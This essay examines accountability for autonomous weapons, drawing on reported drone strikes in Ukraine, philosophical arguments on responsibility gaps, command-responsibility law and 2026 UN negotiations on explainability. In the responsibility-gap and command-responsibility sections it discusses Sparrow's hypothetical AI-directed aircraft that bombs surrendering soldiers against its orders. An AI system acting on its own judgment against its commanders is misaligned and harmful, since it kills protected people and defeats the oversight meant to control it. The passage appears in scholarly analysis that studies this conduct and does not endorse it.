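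Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* gives one of the fuller accounts of an autonomous drone mission. Ten quadcopters were sent to search a set part of the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator" mode and destroy whatever their recognition software found. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to fully autonomous control. The operators saw no video and could not intervene.

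Accounts differ on when people lost control. Главком says it was after the flight out, but 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* says it was at launch. If Главком is right, somebody may have had ten minutes to call the drones back. Homeland Security News Wire describes the drones as "cut off from their communications link", which might suggest jamming. But AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "There is no connection to the drone at all," which suggests that the mode was designed to work without a link.

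Operators then sent piloted drones to inspect the area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports the losses as two soldiers killed, while Главком reports them as several soldiers and a truck. 24 Канал quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "a couple of soldiers, one truck". There is no video of the attack.

Small Wars Journal rightly adds "if true". A manufacturer made the claim at an event organized by the Ukrainian embassy. He also said officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, so he has a commercial interest in showing the technology works.

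If the account is accurate, nobody could have asked a drone during its search whether it had found the truck, or whether a man in its camera's view was fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. The order covered everything the software found in the area, so it would have explained any attack in the same way, but not why the software recognized one object and missed another.

The inspectors could not explain that either. There were ten drones but only three known targets, two soldiers and a truck, and none of these accounts describes what the other drones did. They may have found nothing, crashed or hit something that the inspectors overlooked. The test also took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, so another weapon might have killed the soldiers.

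### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left more evidence, but accounts of it differ in emphasis. Homeland Security News Wire stresses that the drone had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, which led Ukrainian air defence commanders to conclude that it was fully autonomous. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* stresses that operators had directed it to a particular petrol station and that it chose its own target only in the final stretch of its flight.

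These accounts conflict only if "directed" means that someone steered the drone in flight, which would have required a link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, describes an operator programming the drone to fly to a target such as a petrol station, where the drone picks out an object such as a propane tank. If so, a person chose the station, and after launch the drone navigated and chose its aim point on its own.

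The person may have chosen more than that. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that operators programmed the drone to destroy the propane tanks. If so, a Russian officer could explain why the drone went to that station and why it looked for propane tanks. The software would only have recognized the tanks and selected which one to hit.

The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have questioned or recalled the drone. Ukrainian officials also said it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. But a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without using a radio or choosing a target, so the onboard computer is better evidence of autonomous targeting. According to Meduza, officials said the computer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. The computer's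 code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognize.

The sources are less clear about which drone each piece of evidence came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to computer modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider reports that the computers were in the wreckage of other drones. Reporters saw two wrecks with Nvidia modules, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the *New York Times* article. *Armele invizibile ale Moscovei* names a different computer, the FlyCore FC-202, in another recovered Molniya. Investigators therefore cannot assume that code from one drone ran on all of them.

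In any case, the list of targets does not explain the deaths. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Explaining the deaths requires knowing why the drone hit the building instead of flying over it. Its terrain images may have been out of date, or it may have turned towards a tank too late. A flight log or the camera's last images might settle this, but Meduza, Tom's Hardware and The Insider mention neither among the things investigators recovered.

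Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that on jammed missions no one can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike, and that only what people entered before launch still counts for liability. The claim about verification is too strong, because a drone that crashes intact may preserve its records. But the evidence from Zaporizhzhia mostly fits his argument, since the terrain images and target code were on board before launch. The Russian unit presumably had copies, but without a transmission or wreckage, it may have known less about the flight than the Ukrainians did.

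### What can stand in for a question

Limiting where and when a vehicle may operate reduces the harm it can do while nobody can question it. Ayeza Areej, writing in Homeland Security News Wire, wants clear limits of this kind for adaptive systems. The Bakhmut drones were reportedly restricted to a set area, but that restriction does not explain any choice they made inside it.

The safety of such a limit also depends on how well the commander knows who is in the area. In the ten minutes that the drones took to arrive, a person walking at 5 km/h could have covered about 800 metres and entered an area that was empty at launch. A short time limit reduces this risk but does not remove it. The vehicle must also determine its own position correctly, or it may leave the area without detecting the error. Restricting where a drone may attack also does not control where it crashes, as the wall in Zaporizhzhia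 shows.

Rehearsal in simulation allows the commander to ask questions at length before the mission, with no radio signal for an enemy to detect. It can also help estimate how often a vehicle makes bad choices. If the vehicle makes 1,000 independent simulated choices without a bad one, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the 20 vehicles in the earlier example could still make almost two bad choices an hour. If the simulated map left out an apartment building, every rehearsal could succeed and the real drone could still hit it. Advance control directives also depend on rehearsal, so they share this weakness.

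A stored log can show what the vehicle sensed and how its software scored the alternatives, but only if someone recovers it. If 14 of 20 scout vehicles return, the missing six may well have made the choices that most need explaining. With attack drones, the surviving logs come disproportionately from duds and crashes.

A drone could transmit a short record just before impact, when secrecy matters least because the explosion is about to reveal the drone. A jammer could still block the message, and the drone would need the antenna that its designers left out. A crash-proof recorder would avoid both problems, but it could easily cost more than a Molniya drone, which Báo Hà Tĩnh prices at about $300.

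Good records can also help the enemy. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A log of how a drone had scored each object would help them learn which disguises worked. An army therefore has good reason to encrypt its logs, but encryption would also keep them from the other side's investigators, who may be the only people with access to the wreck.

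Questioning the vehicle afterwards can help only with later launches, and it works poorly if the vehicle does not return with its log. Engineers can run a copy of its software on a reconstruction of the scene, but they have to guess what its camera recorded. According to Meduza, the Molniyas attacked Zaporizhzhia in waves, so a commander could in principle have held back the second wave until engineers had examined the first. But because the drones neither transmitted nor returned, the engineers would have had no record of the first wave's choices.

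## Who is accountable for the machine's choice

Engineers may never learn why the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit an apartment building, but people built, programmed and launched it. Others could ask those people to account for the deaths, or blame them, or put them on trial. A machine's explanation helps more with some of these than with others.

### Answering, blame and liability

A person is answerable for an event if others can rightly demand an account of it. A person is blameworthy if they acted wrongly and others can fairly resent it. A person is legally liable if a court or other authority can punish them or order compensation. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives answerability and blame as two meanings of "responsible". In the first sense, a responsible person can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked. In the second, they are an appropriate target for attitudes such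 as resentment and gratitude.

Someone can be answerable without deserving much blame. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision. The navy relieves her of command because she remains answerable for how well her crew works without her. She may deserve little blame for the collision, and a court might not convict her of anything.

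A vehicle's explanation contributes most to answerability. A commander who has to account for an attack needs to know what the vehicle detected and which rule it applied, but she has to give the account herself. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. They can't learn either from a network's score of 0.91 for "troop carrier".

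Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Most of the evidence is in orders, test reports and emails, not in the vehicle. Legal liability depends on the type of case. A criminal court usually has to establish someone's state of mind, while a claim for compensation may need only proof of a defect.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do. An operator who follows the manual therefore controls the machine and takes responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

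A machine that learns in use does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gained on Mars. Matthias calls cases like this "responsibility gaps", because nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does.

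Sparrow applies a similar thought to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers the programmer, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself, and concludes that none of them is a satisfactory person or thing to hold responsible. Together, the two papers support this argument:

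1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths.
2. People are responsible only for what they can control or foresee.
3. Nobody controls or foresees the choices of a sufficiently autonomous machine.
4. The machine cannot take the blame itself, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths it causes, and using it in war is wrong.

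Sparrow gives two reasons for requiring that someone be responsible. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying who committed it. Critics reply that armies already cause deaths for which nobody is at fault. A satellite-guided bomb may hit a house because of a guidance error, even though the pilot and commander reasonably relied on a tested weapon. In *Command Responsibility*, the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller (2021) writes that they have probably broken no law. Some philosophers add that respecting an enemy requires distributing risk fairly, not finding a culprit for every death. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem.

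Sparrow anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that by their nature typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. The disagreement therefore depends on how often machines would kill without anyone being at fault. The comparison with the stray bomb would hold for rare malfunctions, but not for a learning weapon that regularly acted in ways its makers did not expect.

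People design the machine, approve its test results, and choose where and when to use it. The claim that nobody controls or foresees its choices seems to overlook these decisions. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, regards autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools and places responsibility on the people who delegate tasks to them. He compares this to the case of Steven Green, an American soldier who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl in Iraq and killed her family. Green had enlisted with a waiver for his criminal record, and in a mental health screening he mentioned four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His leaders kept him on duty. Schieman blames them as well as Green, because they had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets.

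Green's leaders had warnings, so the comparison works well for a weapon with a known defect but less well for one that has passed every test. Green himself was also guilty of murder, whereas Schieman accuses Green's leaders mostly of negligence. If a machine had done the killing, negligence might be the only wrong left to punish. Anyone who thinks a massacre calls for a graver charge will feel that part of the gap remains.

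Filler argues that commanders must not use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand how it will behave, and that those who authorize its use anyway are culpable. This is convincing when people can tell in advance that they do not understand the system, but they may not be able to tell if the machine has been well tested.

Sparrow also assumes that the actions of a truly autonomous agent belong to that agent alone. Schieman objects that no soldier has ever been autonomous in this sense, since soldiers fight for their country's ends and share responsibility with those who direct them. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow acknowledges that the argument from respect for the enemy is weaker if autonomous weapons are only tools people use to kill, but he still favours a ban.

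Most people who reply about punishment concede that punishing a machine makes little sense. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) notes that punishment usually aims at retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation or incapacitation, and thinks that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of these aims, though deactivating it arguably does incapacitate it.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of the post. The bereaved would then have someone to question. On these terms, it seems fair to take away the officer's command, as it does for the sleeping captain, but not to send the officer to prison for something nobody could have foreseen.

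Explanations can narrow the accountability gap by improving foresight. If a commander can question the vehicle's planner about hypothetical cases before a mission, she can anticipate many of its choices. This gives her more control over the vehicle, and she can no longer excuse those choices as unforeseeable.

### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility might fill some of what remains of the gap, because prosecutors do not have to prove that the commander ordered or wanted the crime. The supporters of meaningful human command rely on it partly for this reason. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires proof of the following:

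- The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish those crimes.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so.
- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution.
- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

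The earlier tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether commanders "had reason to know", meaning that they already had information that should have alerted them. The "should have known" standard is more demanding because it obliges commanders to seek out information.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a machine can count as a subordinate. They write about software that attacks computer networks, but most of their reasoning would also apply to vehicles. A commander can give such a weapon orders, restrict its targets, monitor it and withdraw it, much as she can with soldiers. She can't punish it, but the court has interpreted "repress" to include restraining, which she can do by correcting the software or taking the weapon out of service. The weapon also can't intend a crime, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the wrongful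 act is enough, because a superior can be liable even when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity.

Spadaro rejects the comparison. Commanders direct, limit and withdraw every weapon they have, but that does not make a weapon a subordinate. Effective control is a relationship between people, and some of the signs that courts look for, such as the power to promote or discipline, make no sense for a machine. She also points out that a human being is excused only in exceptional cases, whereas no machine can ever form a criminal intention. On her view, a superior can be liable for failing to stop a crime only if a human subordinate committed the complete crime, so if the operator of a weapon did not have the required state of mind, neither the operator nor the commander is guilty.

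Spadaro's reading fits the existing law better, because Article 28 speaks of forces and subordinates, and courts have applied those words to people. Buchan and Tsagourias's reading would hold more careless commanders responsible, but it would not cover Sparrow's bomber either. They accept that command responsibility cannot arise when a weapon goes rogue and pursues a goal outside its commander's framework of command. A machine that killed prisoners for its own reasons, against its orders, would probably be such a case.

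Commanders have much the same practical duties in both papers. They should understand the weapon, limit where and when it operates, and correct or withdraw it once they learn of a problem. Buchan and Tsagourias add that commanders cannot use a lack of technical expertise as an excuse, and must scrutinize what a weapon reports instead of accepting it.

### Being able to find out why

Miller proposes using command responsibility to define the vague phrase "meaningful human control" as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Designers would have to ensure that commanders can understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, restrict at least the time and place of its use, and effectively investigate why it took an unexpected action.

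The duty to investigate makes explanation a legal matter. Miller accepts that a commander may not be liable the first time a weapon does something unforeseeable. The commander must still report the incident, and because AI is so complex, a higher headquarters with access to experts would probably investigate. A commander who ignores the incident and keeps using the weapon in the same way could be criminally liable for what happens next. Miller quotes Michael Meier, a legal adviser to the US Army, who thinks the test is "whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable".

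If investigators cannot establish the cause, Miller thinks the commander would have to restrict the weapon severely or conclude that she can no longer use it lawfully. He therefore considers "understandable AI", which lets people review the basis of a machine's actions, essential to the lawful use of autonomous weapons. Filler would move the requirement earlier, because he thinks a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

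Whether one error makes a later one foreseeable depends on whether they have the same cause, so Miller's claim that an action is unforeseeable only the first time is too simple. Suppose an autonomous vehicle attacks a school bus in fog and later attacks an ambulance in sunshine. The first attack was a warning if the bus and the ambulance both had a row of side windows that the network associated with troop carriers, but it may not have been if fog caused it. An explanation therefore helps to determine what the commander should have foreseen, and an unfaithful one could lead her to guard against the wrong danger.

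Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard when AI systems carry out many tasks across a mission. They would ask instead whether the commander acted reasonably. Armies would then have to train officers to recognize the settings and risks for which a system is suitable, as well as how to operate it. This training would have to be common enough for fellow officers to judge what a reasonable commander would have done. Jenks and Roff also want "acquisition accountability", under which the officials who review and approve a weapon, rather than the commander, could face criminal liability for objectively foreseeable violations.

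The change of standard may be smaller than it sounds. Buchan and Tsagourias already interpret "should have known" as what a reasonable commander in that position would have known, and they accept that even a reasonable commander could fail to predict what a highly autonomous weapon will do. Making the approving officials liable is a bigger change and a sensible one, since a commander in the field cannot repeat years of testing. But it seems wrong to remove all of the commander's liability if she has learned of a defect that the officials missed.

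### An ambulance taken for a troop carrier

In an invented case, an armed ground vehicle guards a road at dusk. Its orders allow it to fire on anything that its network identifies as a troop carrier with a score of at least 0.85, unless the operator vetoes the shot within five seconds. It fires on an ambulance, which humanitarian law protects, and kills the driver and two patients.

The log shows scores of 0.91 for "troop carrier" and 0.05 for "ambulance". It also records that the camera was working, the vehicle was inside its permitted area and the operator sent no veto. Mud covered the red cross on the ambulance's rear door. When engineers replay the scene with the cross visible, the score for "troop carrier" drops to 0.30 and the vehicle does not fire. Changing the light makes little difference. These tests give the engineers a faithful explanation of the attack, which is that the vehicle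 mistook the ambulance for a troop carrier because mud hid the cross.

Suppose that warnings had reached the commander. In an exercise three weeks earlier, the same type of vehicle misidentified 12 of 200 muddy ambulances, or 6%. The testers sent her the result, and she acknowledged it but changed nothing. If 10 muddy ambulances were likely to use the road, and each had an independent 6% chance of being misidentified, the chance of at least one error was

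1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

The commander accepted an almost even chance of attacking an ambulance. She could have kept the vehicle off the road during evacuations, required the operator to approve each shot, or raised the threshold to 0.95, which would have prevented this attack. Unless she had a very good reason for leaving the settings alone, she is plainly to blame.

It is less clear whether the commander is guilty of a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander should have known from misidentifications in training that crimes were likely, and they would treat the vehicle as her subordinate. Miller would also hold her liable for failing to take necessary precautions. Spadaro would first look for a person who had committed a complete war crime, but the operator, whom nobody had warned, did not intend to attack an ambulance.

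Prosecutors might charge the commander directly instead, but Spadaro notes that the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty that the result will follow. A 46% chance falls well short of that. With 50 muddy ambulances the chance would rise to about 95%, and it would be much harder to say whether she met the standard. Some other war crimes provisions have a lower threshold. For instance, under the Red Cross commentary on the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, "wilfully" includes recklessness, which describes her conduct better.

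Suppose that there had been no warnings, that the vehicle had identified 3,000 ambulances in tests without an error, and that the commander had used it only in the conditions the army had approved. She still has to report the attack and account for it, but she has done nothing to deserve blame. The investigators find that every ambulance in the tests was clean. A vehicle meant for unpaved roads was bound to meet muddy ambulances, so the testers, and the officials who accepted their report, have to explain why the tests included none. Under Jenks and Roff's proposal, those officials could be criminally liable if the error was objectively foreseeable.

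The manufacturer's responsibility depends on what it told the army. If it stated in the manual that the network needed a visible emblem, the army used the vehicle outside its specification, and by Matthias's reasoning the army is responsible. If the manufacturer knew of the weakness and did not disclose it, it misled everyone after it in the chain. Buchan and Tsagourias would not apply command responsibility to manufacturers, because they do not command the weapon, but domestic law might still require them to pay compensation.

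| | The commander had warnings | Nobody had warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | To blame for changing nothing; criminal liability disputed | Answerable, but not to blame for this attack |
| Operator | To blame only if the warning reached the operator and there was time to act on it | Little or no blame |
| Tester | Gave proper warning | Has to explain why no test included mud |
| Manufacturer | Has to show whether it knew of the error and offered a correction | May owe compensation; to blame if it hid the weakness |

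The vehicle's log of the attack is identical in both versions. Investigators need the log to establish that mud caused the error, and the commander's messages to establish whether she knew about the problem with mud. If the replays had shown that darkness caused the error, the warning about mud would have concerned a different fault, and ignoring it would not have led to these deaths.

The attack itself is a warning to the commander who had none before it. If she sends the vehicle out the next evening with the same settings, she is in the same position as the commander who ignored the testers.

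### Blaming the nearest operator

The log also shows that the vehicle notified the operator of its target at 19:42:10 and received no veto. A language model writing up the incident could accurately report that the operator had a chance to prevent the attack and did not take it. Readers might conclude that the operator was at fault.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator with little real control may likewise take the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organizations behind it. In this case, the operator had five seconds, a dim image of a muddy vehicle and perhaps 19 other vehicles to watch.

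Filler describes a matching danger among senior leaders, which he calls "moral car washing". They claim that they lacked the knowledge or control to be responsible, so accountability falls on their subordinates. A confident explanation from the machine can help leaders avoid responsibility. "The system rated the target at 91%" sounds like a reason for the attack, although someone had to decide that 85% was enough.

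Any contrastive explanation depends on the question asked, and here the question affects who is held accountable. "Why did nobody stop the shot?" leads to the operator, "Why was the vehicle guarding a road that ambulances used?" to the commander, and "Why did mud hide the ambulance from the network?" to the testers and the manufacturer. All three questions can have true answers, so an accident board that asked only about the shot could blame the operator even if everything it believed was true.

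Filler nevertheless thinks that good records strengthen accountability. An AI system can log the information it used and the options it rejected in more detail than a tired officer could recall. He distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. In his view, an audit trail provides evidence for holding a commander to account and does not excuse her. He wants tamper-resistant logs that connect every lethal outcome to the people who authorized it. He also wants accepted risks, design compromises and operational shortcuts to be attributable to identifiable people.

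Logs that broad would largely answer the worry about crumple zones, but a log that starts when the vehicle sets off would make it worse, because the operator may be the only person whose actions it records. For the ambulance, a fair audit trail would need to show who set the threshold at 0.85, who approved tests that included no muddy ambulances, who received the warning and who chose the road. It should also include the image on the operator's screen and how many other alerts arrived in the same five seconds.

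## Whether a weapon must be able to explain itself

A full audit trail exists only if somebody has decided to keep one. Several governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, want international rules to call for autonomous weapons to be explainable, meaning that people should be able to explain what a weapon does. Their proposals would not require the weapon to answer questions itself.

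### The argument from the law of attack

Humanitarian law places three duties on anyone who plans an attack. They must distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). They must also do what is feasible to spare civilians (precautions). The legal argument for explainability starts from these duties:

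1. An attack is lawful only if a person has judged that it will meet them.
2. To judge that, the person must foresee what the weapon will do.
3. To foresee what the weapon will do, the person must understand why it acts as it does.
4. An army therefore may not attack with a weapon whose choices nobody can explain.

According to Human Rights Watch, the report that governments in the UN's expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026 affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Russia joined the consensus but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

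The need for foresight follows fairly directly from the duties, since nobody can weigh civilian harm they cannot anticipate. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports an ICRC warning that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of machine-made transcripts of the September talks, includes a joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security. The two organizations acknowledged that no humanitarian law treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that proportionality and precautions presume an ability to foresee what an attack will do.

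Israel's delegation wanted a weaker standard. It said the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm, using the information reasonably available before the attack, and that the unexpected often happens on a battlefield. This is a fair objection to demanding certainty, but it does not remove the need for foresight. Israel itself was willing to ask that weapons work in a "sufficiently predictable" manner.

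The claim that foresight requires understanding is much weaker, because people often predict things they cannot explain. A sergeant may know from experience that a mine-clearing robot stops in heavy rain, and plan around it, without knowing why.

Some of the governments that defend explainability do not rely on this step either. At the talks, Pakistan's delegate distinguished the technical terms by purpose. Predictability lets people anticipate what a weapon will do, and reliability means that it does so consistently. Traceability and explainability let investigators establish afterwards what happened and who was accountable. Brazil divided the terms in much the same way. Both governments therefore defend explainability mainly for its use after an attack.

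Italy's delegate gave a reason for wanting explanations that also applies before a weapon is used, which is that understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps people find and correct its biases. Suppose a network has learned to recognize fighters partly by a style of jacket, and the army has tested it only in a region where civilians do not wear that jacket. The network would do very well in those tests. A commander about to use the weapon in the next valley, where farmers do wear the jacket, would learn much more from an explanation of how the network identifies fighters than from the test results.

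### Whether tested reliability is enough

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers who use a weapon mostly need to predict what it will do, not explain why it does it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals and guns that defend ships by picking out incoming missiles from their speed and heading. Soldiers can use such weapons responsibly if they know when the weapons will work and when they won't, and training can teach them this without making them engineers.

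Other weapons use networks that nobody fully understands. Wood thinks this matters little where mistakes about targets are unlikely, as in a dogfight between fighter jets. For harder settings, he recommends building close teams of people and machines, and compares the machines to animals in combat roles. A handler can learn what a dog will do without a full explanation of its behaviour. On this view, explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or repair one that has started to behave in new and unwanted ways.

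He also thinks that requiring explainability could do harm. The requirement might become a formality, and soldiers might expect a weapon to make fewer mistakes because it was certified as explainable. Armies would then have less reason to invest in training people and machines together.

This is a good argument against treating explainability as a guarantee. But the comparison with animals holds only until the next software update, which may change the weapon so much that the handler is in effect working with a different animal. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their weapons to hold fire in doubtful cases, even though they will then miss more real targets.

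The line he draws between repairing a weapon and using it is also hard to keep in a war. The commander of the vehicle that fired on the muddy ambulance needed to know why it had fired before she sent it out again. If mud was the problem, keeping the vehicle off the road at night would not have helped. Explanations can also help operators during a mission, as they did in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues.

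The most serious difficulty for a defence based on testing is that tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test, while an enemy looks for conditions that nobody did. Here is an invented case. An army tests a drone that attacks rocket launchers by showing it 5,000 vehicles that are not launchers. It attacks five of them, an error rate of 0.1%. None of the vehicles carried a stack of pipes, and the drone would attack 30% of those that do. If *s* is the share of harmless vehicles that carry pipes, the true error rate is

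error rate = 0.001 × (1 − *s*) + 0.3 × *s*

In ordinary traffic, perhaps one vehicle in 1,000 carries pipes. The error rate is then about 0.13%, close to the army's figure of 0.1%, so the test was a good guide. But if the enemy discovered the weakness, loaded pipes onto 100 old lorries and parked them beside apartment blocks to draw fire, drones of this type would attack about 30 of them. The army's figure would still be accurate for the traffic it tested, but it would be no use in deciding whether to attack in that street.

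If engineers had known that the network responded to a row of long cylinders, they would probably have tested it on pipes. Explanations can therefore help engineers foresee problems by showing which tests are missing.

A defender of testing could reply that the army can pay people to try to fool the weapon before an enemy does, restrict its use to tested conditions, test it again after every update, and withdraw it the first time it behaves unexpectedly. The defender could add that explanations have gaps too, because engineers find a factor only if they think to look for it.

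These are sensible precautions, but the restriction to tested conditions can be hard to follow. Commanders would recognize fog or snow as new conditions, but they might see nothing unusual about a lorry carrying pipes unless somebody had told them that the network was sensitive to pipes. Testing alone looks adequate for a missile that homes in on a known radar signal over open sea, but much less so for a learned network that has to pick out vehicles among houses.

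Governments that agree on testing still disagree about what a proper test is. Mexico, Australia and Ireland wanted the UN draft's paragraph on simulations to call for "realistic" ones. Mexico said that tests should reflect how unpredictable combat is, and Ireland thought purely virtual simulations would not be enough. The ICRC suggested simulations that represent the expected environment as far as feasible. The United Kingdom asked whether simulations were necessary if an army could establish a weapon's performance by other means. Brazil worried that loose wording might let states treat real operations as tests. Utrecht University objected to removing the word "variable" before "environments", because a state could then test a weapon in a narrow range of places and use it elsewhere.

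### What armies have already promised

Several military organisations have already committed themselves to some form of explainability. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review procedures. Under the US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles, AI should be traceable, which means that the relevant staff should appropriately understand the technology and how it was developed, and that its data sources, design and documentation should be auditable. Since 2022, British defence policy has required the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to provide ways of achieving it. Whether all three policies remained unchanged in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

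These commitments concern AI in general. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets similar requirements for weapons: personnel must be able to explain the technology, and operators must get feedback on a system's status. The update that President Trump ordered in June had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* report. The 2023 directive was then still the latest public version.

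None of these documents gives an operator a right to question the machine during a mission. Training courses, manuals, test reports and design records could satisfy each of them. Under the 2023 directive, the operator of the vehicle that fired on the ambulance should have been able to see that it was about to fire, but had no right to ask what it had classified the target as or how close the alternatives were.

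The British delegation came somewhat closer to such a right at the UN talks, where it proposed that a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to those who make decisions about developing and using it. An operator who has to decide whether to veto a shot is arguably one of those people. But a government could say it had met this requirement by explaining the weapon to the operator in training.

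### Four words in a UN draft

The UN expert group working under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had the task of agreeing on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable". It would have prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It included a request for states to ensure that those responsible for a weapon could "adequately" anticipate and control its effects. The draft also listed "understandable human-machine interfaces", the item closest to helping an operator during a mission.

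By September 2026 a paragraph of the draft contained all four words, and several delegations welcomed their return. It recommended that states ensure that these weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. The United Nations transcript of a morning session that week shows how far apart the delegations were:

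| Delegation | What it wanted | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Keep all four words | People cannot judge an attack or investigate it afterwards without them |
| Brazil | Keep all four words | The law requires people to anticipate and limit effects, and accountability requires explanations |
| France | Add "adequately" or "sufficiently" | Total explainability may be impossible or unnecessary for systems that use machine learning |
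| Turkey | Restore "adequately" or a similar word | Nobody can guarantee how a complex system will behave |
| India | Work on "predictable" and "reliable"; reservations about the other two | "Explainable" and "traceable" have no agreed meaning or clear consequences for design |
| Israel | "Sufficiently predictable and reliable" only | The other terms set unclear standards, and the law does not require certainty about effects |
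| China | Delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" | Rules should respect national jurisdiction and differing military circumstances |
| Russia | Define the terms first | Nobody has established what they mean in practice |
| United States | Replace the paragraph with testing for reliability, tied to the rules on attack | The law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon |

The dispute over "adequately" had some substance. The Chair had removed the word in response to complaints about ambiguous wording. Including it let each state decide for itself how much explanation was enough, but without it a strict reader could conclude that no weapon with a learned network would ever pass.

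Australia said that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. By that standard, a gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea would need little explanation, while a drone that searches a town for vehicles would need a great deal. Singapore and Japan also wanted to qualify the requirement for explainability.

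The complaint that nobody knew what the words meant was partly justified. The British delegate pointed out that engineers generally use "traceable" to mean that the data and decision logic behind a system's output can be reconstructed, not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable person. Pakistan and Brazil defended the word mainly for the sake of accountability. A record of the decision logic would help establish who was accountable, but the ambulance case shows that investigators also need the commander's messages and the testers' reports.

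Russia and India could have asked for definitions of the words instead of resisting them, and Russia did say it was ready to work on definitions. The University of Nottingham's delegation proposed a set the next day, according to the United Nations transcript. It defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions. Explainability in this sense is a modest demand. A thorough test report might meet it even if nobody could say why the network had picked one lorry over another, so Wood might have few objections to it.

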